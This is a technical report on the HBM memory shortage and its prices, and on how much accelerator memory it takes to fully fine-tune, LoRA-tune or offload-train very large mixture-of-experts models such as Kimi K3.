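|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, average of all HBM | $17 | $4,900 |
| TrendForce, average of all HBM | $30 | $8,500 |
| *Korea Economic Daily*, HBM4 | $36 | $10,400 |
| TrendForce, range for HBM4 | $24 to $44 | $6,900 to $12,700 |

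The contract talks suggest that Goldman Sachs's estimate was too low. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, quotes a securities analyst who said in October that Samsung was getting about $4 to the high $4s per gigabit for HBM4. That is between $1,150 and $1,400 a stack. SK Hynix was reportedly getting closer to $3 per gigabit on some orders. Neither company has confirmed its prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that some recent long-term agreements include price ceilings, but TrendForce still expected HBM contract prices to rise by 70 to 140%.

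Little of the increase reflects higher production costs. Parameter's *Samsung stock hits record high* reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimated Samsung's operating margin at 50 to 60% in February 2026, when the company was asking about $700 for an HBM4 stack. That implies a cost of $280 to $350, which, if unchanged, would be only about a quarter of a $1,300 price. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be very far off for manufacturing cost to explain most of the price.

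The shortage may also hold back capacity directly. Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra, its accelerator for 2027, stacks of twelve HBM4E dies, for a total of 384 GB. Since the third quarter of 2026 it has been considering smaller configurations, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). With eight stacks in each case, the options work out as follows:

| Stack | Memory per GPU |
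|---|---|
| HBM4E, twelve dies | 384 GB |
| HBM4, twelve dies | 288 GB |
| HBM4E, eight dies | 256 GB |
| HBM4, eight dies | 192 GB |

Two of the four designs Nvidia was considering would leave Rubin Ultra with less memory than the B300 had in 2025. A gigabyte in an eight-die stack also costs 10 to 20% more than one in a twelve-die stack, because fewer dies share the cost of the base die. But with eight-die stacks, the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. Nvidia had not settled on a design by August, partly because suppliers had yet to prove that they could make twelve-die HBM4E in volume.

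### Do chip makers hold memory back on cheaper cards?

Gaming cards don't use HBM, so the difficulty of making it can't explain why they have so little memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of GDDR7, a fast kind of DRAM that comes in separate chips on the circuit board, without an interposer. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that uses the same GPU design, has 96 GB of GDDR7 and costs far more. Nvidia could evidently build a gaming card with that much memory, but a cheap one would compete with its professional products.

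This commercial choice may matter more than HBM to a university laboratory that buys gaming cards, but it is a poor explanation for the memory limits of the most expensive accelerators. AMD and Nvidia both offer 288 GB on those, so either company would risk losing customers to the other if it held memory back. Nvidia is also considering cuts to Rubin Ultra while suppliers cannot make enough HBM to meet demand. The shortage gives Nvidia another reason to limit memory on gaming cards, because GDDR7 is also a form of DRAM.

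### Is this an ordinary shortage that will end in a glut?

Memory makers have long built too many factories in good years and cut back in bad ones. TechInsights considers the current shortage in some ways a classic reversal of the 2023 glut, when the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for CSIS, names future overcapacity as one of the risks that the surge in demand for HBM has created.

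The timing would fit another cycle. The price boom of 2016 to 2018 lasted about nine quarters, according to TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026), and a boom of the same length from the third quarter of 2025 would end in the autumn of 2027. New plants should begin to ease the shortage at about that time. In *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants before late 2027, and Kim reports that the large Korean plants now under construction will not be fully operational until 2028. Investors may already be worried. TMTPost's *史上最好的一份财报* reported in November that SK Hynix's shares had lost more than half their value since the middle of the year, even though its operating profit in a single quarter of 2026 was 1.77 times its profit for all of 2025.

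Fear of a glut could also keep suppliers from expanding, which would delay one. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says chip companies remain conservative because "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". A new memory plant costs $15 to $20 billion, and a company that opens one just as prices collapse may struggle to earn that back. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes "deliberate supply discipline" among the big producers and expects shortages in some segments to last beyond 2027.

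A glut would lower prices, but HBM would still use more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM and still be difficult to stack. Before the shortage, when the market was close to normal, HBM cost about three times as much as ordinary DRAM, roughly in line with the silicon it uses. At SK Hynix's reported price for HBM3E in late 2025, the memory for a 288 GB accelerator cost about $2,800. The market cycle can account for most of the difference between that and $10,400, but even after a crash HBM would probably still cost several times as much as ordinary memory.

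### Signs that supply is easing

DRAM prices are already rising more slowly. TrendForce forecasts increases of 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and 0 to 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its forecasts still add up to an increase of 8 to 31% over 2027. Price growth can also slow because buyers can't afford further increases. Tom's Hardware attributes the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 to electronics makers that could no longer pass the cost on to their customers.

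Better evidence would be spot prices that stay below contract prices for several months, or suppliers' stocks growing while their factories run at full capacity. If Nvidia kept twelve-die HBM4E for Rubin Ultra, that would suggest the company had secured enough of the memory. HBM shipments would also have to catch up with demand. TrendForce expects shipments to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects demand to grow by 76%.

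Talks on HBM prices for 2028 should take place during 2027 and will show whether buyers have regained any bargaining power. Most HBM contracts fix prices for a year, so even a sharp fall in DRAM prices next summer might not make accelerators cheaper to build until 2028.

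## How much memory fine-tuning needs

Training every parameter of Kimi K3 would take about 45 TB of accelerator memory, nearly 29 times the size of its download. That is 156 chips with 288 GB each, not counting memory for the training texts. Training an adapter for the same model could take about 2 TB, or seven of them.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes examples and predicts their tokens. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. An algorithm called an optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

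Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Leaving out some small corrections, it computes

change in parameter = −learning rate × m ÷ √v

The learning rate is a small number that sets the overall pace of training. Dividing by √v keeps the steps similar in size across parameters, whether their gradients tend to be large or small.

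*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley et al., 2019) adds up the memory needed for training in mixed precision, the usual way to train large models. The software does most of its arithmetic at 16 bits, which is faster, but keeps the optimizer's records at 32 bits.

| What the accelerators store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameters at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy of the parameters at 32 bits | 4 |
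| Running average of the gradients at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of their squares at 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 3 GB of memory to store but at least 24 GB to train, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes 44.8 TB to train.

The master copy keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. A 16-bit number has few significant digits, so if an update is much smaller than the parameter, adding it may leave the parameter unchanged. At 32 bits, such updates add up over many steps. *SONAR-MOE* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without a master copy, and after 2,000 steps only 19.3% of the parameters in its experts had changed at all. The paper did not repeat the training with a master copy, so its results don't show how much the lost updates matter.

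Lower figures for full fine-tuning usually come from leaving out some of these records or storing them at lower precision. For example, the figure of about 12 bytes from Dettmers and colleagues excludes the master copy. The table shows what each choice would mean for K3.

| Set-up | Bytes per parameter | Memory for K3 | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision with Adam | 16 | 44.8 TB | 156 |
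| The same, without a master copy | 12 | 33.6 TB | 117 |
| Everything at 16 bits | 8 | 22.4 TB | 78 |
| Everything at 16 bits, but running averages at 8 | 6 | 16.8 TB | 59 |

Mittal and colleagues tested the last two set-ups on a 7-billion-parameter model and got almost the same error on held-out examples. This may not hold for a model 400 times as large. Changing the optimizer can also save memory. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor with a variant of the Muon optimizer, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Muon keeps one running average for most parameters instead of two, which would bring the mixed-precision total down to about 12 bytes per parameter.

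### What activations add

The software also has to keep many of the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, because it needs them in the backward pass. To calculate the gradient of a matrix of parameters, for instance, it needs the numbers that the matrix multiplied. Activations take more memory when the model processes more text at once, and they can take more than the 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 needs about 60 GB for activations, in addition to the 24 GB, when it trains on 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each.

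Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give a formula for one layer of a standard Transformer at 16 bits:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each text, b is the batch size (the number of texts processed together), h is how many numbers represent each token, and a is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. The total doubles when the batch size doubles, but more than doubles when the length of the texts does. This is because attention compares every token with every other token, which makes the second term grow with the square of the length.

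GPT-3 has 96 layers and 96 attention heads and represents each token with 12,288 numbers. For a single text of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 2.87 GB per layer, or 275 GB in all. A text twice as long would need 937 GB.

Training software can avoid most of this by discarding activations and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them, which is called activation recomputation or gradient checkpointing. Full recomputation keeps only the input to each layer, at two bytes per number, and repeats the rest of the forward pass. Selective recomputation repeats only the part of attention that uses a lot of memory but is quick to calculate.

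| Method | GPT-3's activations for one text of 2,048 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 275 GB | none |
| Selective recomputation | 82 GB | 2.7% more arithmetic |
| Full recomputation | 4.8 GB, plus 2.9 GB for the layer in progress | 30 to 40% more time |

Attention was the largest part of the memory problem in 2022. Newer attention software avoids storing the large tables of comparisons between tokens, so the second term of the formula mostly no longer applies.

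Even full recomputation takes a noticeable amount of memory for K3. The model has 93 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers, so the layer inputs alone take 1.33 megabytes per token, about 50 times as much as K3 stores per token when it generates text. A hospital's 500-token clinical note would need only 0.7 GB, but a text of a million tokens would need 1.4 TB, nearly as much as the model's download size. Few organisations could train K3 on texts that long, although it can process them.

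A small group can at least keep the batch size low by using gradient accumulation, in which the software processes one text at a time and adds up the gradients before it updates the parameters. This gives the same update as a large batch but takes longer.

Training software also sets aside memory for temporary buffers, and free memory can end up scattered in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs fail with more than 30% of the memory still free. The figure of 156 chips for K3 is therefore a minimum.

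### Why sharding doesn't reduce the total

The simplest way to train on several GPUs, data parallelism, gives each GPU a full copy of the model and the optimizer state and has each one process different examples. It saves time but no memory, because a model that is too large for one GPU is too large for all of them. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, has each GPU store a different share instead. They work through the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs:

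| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU | Total for 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | 7,680 GB |
| Optimizer state, including the master copy | 31.4 GB | 2,010 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 16.6 GB | 1,060 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB | 120 GB |

Sharding removes the 63 extra copies, but the GPUs together must still hold one full copy, which takes 120 GB at 16 bytes for each of 7.5 billion parameters. Adding more GPUs reduces each GPU's share but not the total. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, or 15.6 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs.

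Full fine-tuning of K3 fits on 156 chips only if software can use all 288 GB of each one. Nvidia lists 262 GB per GPU in its eight-GPU servers, which raises the number to 171 GPUs, or 22 servers. An organisation buying whole racks would need three of Nvidia's GB300 racks. A single rack has more than enough pooled memory to run K3, but less than half of what full fine-tuning requires.

Sharding also increases the traffic between GPUs. Each GPU fetches the parameters it lacks just before it uses them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and then shares its gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that this is 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism. If K3's developers sharded it this way, each GPU would receive about 17 TB per training step, which would take more than five minutes over a 400-gigabit network card.

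Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia consider this kind of sharding less efficient than dividing the calculations among GPUs, and think it suits people who fine-tune models with limited resources. Rajbhandari and colleagues stress that it is much easier to use, because scientists don't have to rewrite the model. Both points seem right for dense models of moderate size. For K3, expert parallelism makes more sense because of the traffic, although it takes more engineering.

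### How LoRA works

LoRA avoids most of the 16 bytes by leaving the original parameters unchanged. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the idea that adapting a model to a new task takes a fairly simple change to each of its matrices. If W is an original matrix, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices. Matrix A condenses the layer's input into r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into a correction to the layer's output. The number r is called the rank. At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

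If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number of trainable parameters is therefore

r × (d + k)

instead of d × k. In GPT-3, the attention matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, so each has 151 million parameters. At rank 4, the adapter for one of them has 4 × 24,576, or 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each layer:

| | Original parameters | Trainable parameters at rank 4 |
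|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 151 million | 98,304 |
| One layer, two matrices adapted | about 1.8 billion | 196,608 |
| All 96 layers | 175 billion | 18.9 million |

The software has to store gradients, a master copy and running averages only for the 18.9 million trainable parameters. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 0.3 GB. The larger adapter that *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites for GPT-3, with 37.7 million parameters, would take only 0.6 GB.

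LoRA still has to run every example forwards and backwards through the original matrices, so they have to stay in memory. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of GPT-3 at 16 bits per parameter. Their 1.2 TB is about 7 bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would take 2.8 TB, which would make the saving eight-fold rather than three-fold.

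After training, the user can add BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. The user can instead keep the adapters separate. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 versions of GPT-3 with separate adapters would need 354 GB of storage, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies.

### QLoRA and the 48 GB card

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory holds parameters that never change, so Dettmers and colleagues stored those at 4 bits. Their method, QLoRA, converts each layer's parameters back to 16 bits for each calculation, then discards the 16-bit version. The adapter stays at 16 bits. Gradients flow through the 4-bit parameters to reach the adapter, but QLoRA updates only the adapter. Updating the 4-bit parameters would be difficult because most updates would be too small to change a 4-bit value.

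Three techniques made this work:

- **A 4-bit format suited to neural networks.** Most parameters are close to zero and few are large. QLoRA spaces its 16 available values accordingly, closer together near zero, so that it uses each of them about equally often.
- **Compressed scaling factors.** QLoRA stores one scaling factor for every 64 parameters. At 32 bits, these factors would add half a bit per parameter. Quantising the factors too reduces that to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model.
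- **Paging.** When a long text causes a spike in memory use, the software temporarily moves the optimizer state to the computer's main memory.

At 4.127 bits per parameter, a 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 34 GB. Dettmers and colleagues list their finished model at 41 GB. They trained it on one 48 GB GPU in 24 hours, using about 9,000 example conversations. Most of their training runs used short texts of no more than 512 tokens, and they warn that longer texts or larger batches could take considerably more memory.

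In the breakdown by Dettmers and colleagues for a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit model takes up 5,048 MB and the adapter's parameters 26 MB. The gradients that pass between layers take 567 MB for one text, or 18 MB with recomputation. Making the adapter smaller would therefore save almost no memory. Dettmers and colleagues instead attached adapters to every matrix in the model, which they found necessary to match full fine-tuning.

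K3 already works with 4-bit parameters, so the person fine-tuning it doesn't have to quantise it and risk damaging it.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder

A dense model with 104 billion parameters, the number active in K3, would need about 1.7 TB of memory, or six chips, for full fine-tuning. K3 needs 27 times as much because, over a whole dataset, the router will send tokens to nearly all of its experts, and each of those needs gradients, a master copy and running averages. Someone could train only the experts that matter most for a task, but would still have to keep the others in memory.

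Adapters also become much larger when they cover every expert. According to the dimensions that Moonshot AI lists, each of K3's experts consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072. An adapter on all 896 experts in each of the 92 layers has

r × (3,584 + 3,072) × 3 × 896 × 92 ≈ 1.65 billion × r

trainable parameters. At rank 1, that is 1.65 billion parameters, which take 26 GB at 16 bytes each. At rank 16, the adapter has 26 billion parameters and takes 0.42 TB. At rank 64, which Dettmers and colleagues used for their dense models, it would take 1.7 TB, more than K3's entire download. The finding that adapters are almost free does not carry over to a model with 82,000 experts.

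Adapting only the attention matrices instead of the experts would avoid this, but it seems to work less well. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters and found that adapting the experts gave the best results on new tasks. Rank 1 on each expert matrix did nearly as well as rank 2, which needs twice as many trainable parameters. Whether rank 1 is also enough for a model of K3's size is still unknown.

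Activations are another problem, because the software copies each token for every expert that will process it. Tarafder, Kestor and colleagues (2026) measured the memory this takes in *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training*, using eight H100s and a four-layer model that sends each token to eight experts. Memory use was around 14 GB per GPU most of the time but jumped to as much as 51 GB whenever the experts ran. A training run fits only if each GPU has enough memory for these brief spikes. K3 sends each token to 16 experts but appears to halve the number of values per token before copying, so the copies would together take up about eight times as much memory as the original token.

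Tarafder and colleagues reduced peak memory use by nearly 14 GB by passing the experts' parameters from GPU to GPU in a ring. Each GPU keeps its own tokens, applies whichever experts have just arrived, and adds the results to a running total, so it never has to make all the copies at once.

### Sonar-MoE

Training can also use less memory for gradients. An ordinary training step calculates gradients from the last layer to the first and only then updates the parameters, so it ends up holding the gradients of the entire model at once. Most of them could have been used and discarded earlier, because Adam updates each parameter using only that parameter's own gradient and running averages.

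Sonar-MoE, which Mittal and colleagues published in November 2026, updates the experts of each layer as soon as their gradients are ready and then deletes those gradients. The GPU therefore holds expert gradients for only one layer at a time. In OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 layers, this reduces the memory for expert gradients from 12.9 GB to 0.8 GB.

| Model | Peak memory, ordinary training | Peak memory, Sonar-MoE | Saving |
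|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | 55.6 GB | 43.6 to 43.8 GB | 21 to 22% |
| Granite 3.1, 3 billion parameters | 26.9 GB | 21.1 to 21.8 GB | 19 to 21% |

The ranges come from two software libraries for running the experts. The saving is enough to fit OLMoE on a 48 GB GPU. Storing the running averages at 8 bits as well reduces the memory needed to about 30 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card.

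With this method, developers can't limit the combined size of all gradients in a step, as many do to prevent one unusual batch from disrupting the model, because the software has already used and deleted most of them. Sonar-MoE keeps the limit only for the parameters outside the experts. This change made little difference in these tests, and the error on held-out examples stayed within 0.003 of ordinary training.

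Large models would probably benefit less from Sonar-MoE. Mittal and colleagues stored everything at 16 bits, so gradients took up 2 of the 8 bytes per parameter. In mixed precision, gradients take up 2 of 16 bytes, so the saving can't exceed one eighth. For K3, Sonar-MoE would reduce the memory needed from 44.8 TB to about 39.4 TB, and the number of chips from 156 to 137. The experiments used one GPU and batches of two short texts. With batches of 32, activations determined peak memory use and the saving disappeared. Gradient accumulation would keep batches small, but Sonar-MoE would then update the experts after each small batch instead of once at the end, which makes it a different and slower training method.

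### Memory by model and method

The next table shows how much memory the three methods need for models of four sizes. The LoRA figures are for an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model. That is close to the size of a rank-16 adapter on all of K3's experts, and a high estimate for a dense model. Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per model parameter, LoRA takes 2.16 and 4-bit LoRA takes about 0.68. The figures exclude activations.

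| Model size | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, frozen parameters at 16 bits | LoRA, frozen parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB (1 chip) | 17 GB (1 chip) | 5.4 GB (1 chip) |
| 70 billion | 1.12 TB (4 chips) | 151 GB (1 chip) | 47 GB (1 chip) |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB (56 chips) | 2.16 TB (8 chips) | 0.68 TB (3 chips) |
| 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB (156 chips) | 6.05 TB (21 chips) | 1.89 TB (7 chips) |

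K3's download is a little larger than the 4-bit estimate, which brings its total to 2.0 TB and still requires seven chips. A server with eight B300s has about 2.1 TB, so it could hold the model and a rank-16 adapter with very little left for activations. At rank 1, the same server would have about half a terabyte free. In theory, one server could be enough to train an adapter for K3, while full fine-tuning would take 22 servers.

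For smaller models, whether ordinary equipment is enough depends on the fine-tuning method. The hospital with a 14-billion-parameter model needs 224 GB for full fine-tuning but less than 10 GB for 4-bit LoRA, which fits easily on a 32 GB gaming card. The university with eight A100s from 2021 has 640 GB of memory. It could fully fine-tune a model with at most 40 billion parameters, or train a 4-bit adapter for one with about 900 billion if the training texts were short.

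Fine-tuning K3 takes so many chips because it needs so much memory. The arithmetic is modest. At six operations per active parameter per token, one pass through the hospital's 25 million tokens of clinical notes would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 could do in under five hours at full speed, or perhaps ten in practice. But the same H100 could hold only about 0.2% of the 44.8 TB. Offloading keeps most of the data in cheaper memory to take advantage of this imbalance.

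### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes extra memory because the accelerators have to generate answers with the model as well as train it. They have to store a key-value cache for the answers in progress and, unless generation and training can share one copy of the parameters, a second copy.

K3's cache is unusually small. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed amount of data for each text, regardless of length. The other 24 together store about 27 kilobytes for each token. If K3 generated 256 answers at once and each reached 32,000 tokens, their caches would take about 0.22 TB, plus the fixed amount for each answer.

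| K3 with reinforcement learning | Training | Parameters for generating | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, separate 4-bit copy | 44.8 TB | 1.56 TB | 0.22 TB | 46.6 TB (162 chips) |
| 4-bit LoRA, separate copy | 2.0 TB | 1.56 TB | 0.22 TB | 3.8 TB (14 chips) |
| 4-bit LoRA, shared parameters | 2.0 TB | none | 0.22 TB | 2.2 TB (8 chips) |

Generating text thus adds only 4% to the memory for full fine-tuning, but it can nearly double the memory for 4-bit LoRA. Sharing the frozen parameters between generation and training avoids most of that increase, but the two then usually have to take turns, which slows the work. Many developers also compare the model with its original version during training to stop it from drifting too far. With LoRA they can do this by switching the adapter off, but full fine-tuning requires another copy of the model. Some algorithms train a second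 model to predict how good each answer will be, which doubles the memory for training if that model is as large as the first.

Training on a long answer takes more memory than generating it. For one answer of 32,000 tokens, the cache takes 0.9 GB during generation, but the activations take at least 43 GB during training, even with full recomputation.

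## What the cheaper methods give up

Training an adapter for Kimi K3 takes about one server, while full fine-tuning takes about 22. An adapter probably works as well as full fine-tuning for teaching the model a format, a style or a skill it can learn by reinforcement learning, but probably works less well for teaching it a new language or a large body of facts. Offloading also avoids the need for a cluster and barely changes the result, but it can make training very slow.

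### The case that LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The best-known case for LoRA is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including one mixture of experts, using adapters from rank 1 to rank 512. They also tried a range of learning rates for every set-up. LoRA worked best at about ten times the rate that suited full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would put one at a disadvantage.

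On small and medium-sized datasets, the model's error fell along nearly the same curve with either method, provided two conditions held. The first is that the adapter covers all layers, especially the feed-forward layers (the experts, in a mixture-of-experts model). An adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one of about the same size on the feed-forward layers.

The second condition is that the adapter has room for what the data contains. Thinking Machines cites earlier work showing that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes up to about one bit per token. Together these give a rough limit:

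tokens an adapter can memorise ≈ 2 × trainable parameters

| Adapter | Trainable parameters | Rough limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers, rank 1 | 3 million | 6 million tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers, rank 8 | 22 million | 44 million tokens |
| Kimi K3, all experts, rank 1 | 1.65 billion | 3.3 billion tokens |
| Kimi K3, all experts, rank 16 | 26 billion | 53 billion tokens |

The hospital's 25 million tokens of clinical notes would fit in the rank-8 adapter for the small model and would take up less than 1% of the smallest adapter for K3. The limit is cautious in one way, since learning general patterns takes less room than memorising every word. But it may be too generous for K3, because most of the tokens in a narrow dataset could go to a few experts, leaving the rest of the adapter unused. An adapter that runs out of room keeps learning, but more slowly than the full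 model would.

Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity. It usually gives each answer a single reward, which conveys about one bit regardless of the answer's length. One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning in that experiment.

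Thinking Machines had a commercial interest in this result, having announced Tinker, its LoRA training service, in the same week (Kellogg, 2025, *ThinkyMachines*). Others have since reproduced parts of the work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter model, both when training on example answers and when using reinforcement learning. The best learning rate for LoRA was again about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning.

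Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models for customers, trained a model to write clinical notes, a task close to the hospital's case. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so the model had about 30 million tokens to learn. The rough limit for an 8-billion-parameter model also falls between ranks 4 and 8, though the close match may be partly luck.

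LoRA also works on K3 itself. LMSYS used it for reinforcement learning and in 12 hours raised K3's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, from 43.3% to 76.7%, a gain of ten questions. The starting score is low for such a strong model, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the test's limits.

### Where full fine-tuning does better

Schulman and his colleagues accept that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when training resembles pre-training. The standard reference is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman and colleagues (2024), which compared the two methods on programming and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new material, especially in continued pre-training, where a model keeps predicting the next token in billions of tokens of new text. They also kept more of their earlier abilities.

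In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA adds strong new components, which they call intruder dimensions, to a model's parameter matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Models trained by the two methods can therefore score the same on a new task but behave differently on others.

The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites similar evidence from instruction tuning, where LoRA stayed closer to the original model and full fine-tuning fitted the new data more closely. A hospital might prefer LoRA because it wants a model that writes notes in the right style and still knows medicine. Someone adding a language that the model barely knows needs the closer fit of full fine-tuning.

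Some of the measured differences come from poor settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, 15 times with each method, at learning rates chosen in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score on validation data by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. With better rates, the gap might well have disappeared.

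The same problem may explain some of the gains reported for the many improved versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten LoRA methods on models with about a billion parameters or fewer and found that all reached a similar peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate. A small organisation using LoRA may need a few extra trial runs to find that rate. Those runs may be unnecessary for reinforcement learning, where Schulman and his colleagues found that LoRA worked well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did.

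Newer results also fit the division between training on rewards and training on large datasets. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their failed attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on AIME 2024. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the difference is about half a question. The same paper cites a finding by Lu (2025) that LoRA lagged full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale supervised training.

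LoRA should therefore be enough for medical note-taking, for most legal drafting, and for theorem proving, where a computer can check each answer and reward the correct ones. For a language with little written material online, the choice depends on how much text is available. An adapter has enough capacity to learn from a few million tokens, but if a university has collected tens of billions, full fine-tuning will probably work better.

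### Adapting mixture-of-experts models

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, but Li and colleagues, who found that adapters work best on the experts, studied three mixture-of-experts models. They trained the models on mathematics problems and on classifying what a user wants, changing one aspect of the method at a time. The table gives average scores across the three models and both tasks.

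| What they varied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Parts of the model adapted | experts only 68.6%, attention and experts 67.0%, attention only 61.7% |
| Form of the expert adapter | inside each expert's matrices 68.5% (rank 1) or 69.1% (rank 2), one shared by the whole layer 68.4%, one beside each expert 64.7% |
| Method | LoRA and its variant DoRA 68.5% each, three other compact methods 41.3 to 60.8% |
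| Penalty for using experts unevenly | none 68.5%, strongest 58.6% |

The choice also affected how much the models forgot. Training only the attention matrices lowered the average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by 10.4 points, while training rank-1 adapters inside the experts raised it by 0.8. Developers often use the penalty in the last row during pre-training to keep all experts in use, but a narrow task may need only some of them.

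These results are a good guide to setting up an adapter, but they don't show how adapters compare with full fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any of the models. They also chose from at most three learning rates, each ten times the last, so one of the weaker methods might have done better at a rate in between.

The closest thing to a direct comparison at around a trillion parameters comes from Mind Lab, a Chinese start-up that sells LoRA training. *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* (Cheng) reports that the company trained Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning on 64 GPUs and came close to full-parameter results with about 10% of the usual hardware. The article gives no scores for either method. The 10% figure also looks too low. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by a Mind Lab researcher,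 puts the minimum for full-parameter training of a K2 model at 288 GPUs, and 64 is 22% of that.

Adapter training at this scale no longer requires a cluster, but it can still require unusual skill. *Orbit*, a free training framework, has run reinforcement learning on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters on one server with eight B200s. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training an adapter for a 744-billion-parameter model on a similar server, with a second server generating answers. The 4-bit model at first took up too much memory. The software then loaded the same block of experts' adapters onto every group of GPUs without reporting an error. Later, the model's rewards collapsed, which the team fixed by removing one term from the training objective. A small group could easily blame LoRA for a poor result caused by an unreported loading error like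 this one.

### How offloading works, and why it is slow

Offloading makes full fine-tuning possible with few GPUs. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. Main memory holds all the parameters, gradients and optimizer state.
2. The GPU receives the parameters of one layer, runs the training texts through it and discards the parameters. The next layer's parameters arrive in the meantime.
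3. For the backward pass, the GPU fetches the layers twice more, once to recalculate activations and once to compute gradients. It sends the gradients back to main memory.
4. The computer's ordinary processor updates the parameters, which saves moving the much larger optimizer state to the GPU and back.

The link between main memory and the GPU limits training speed. A common type of link carries about 26 GB per second, while an H200 reads its own memory at 4,800 GB per second. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 GB at 16 bits, so moving it over the link once takes about 9 seconds, and each training step takes at least 28 seconds, even if the step trains on a single sentence.

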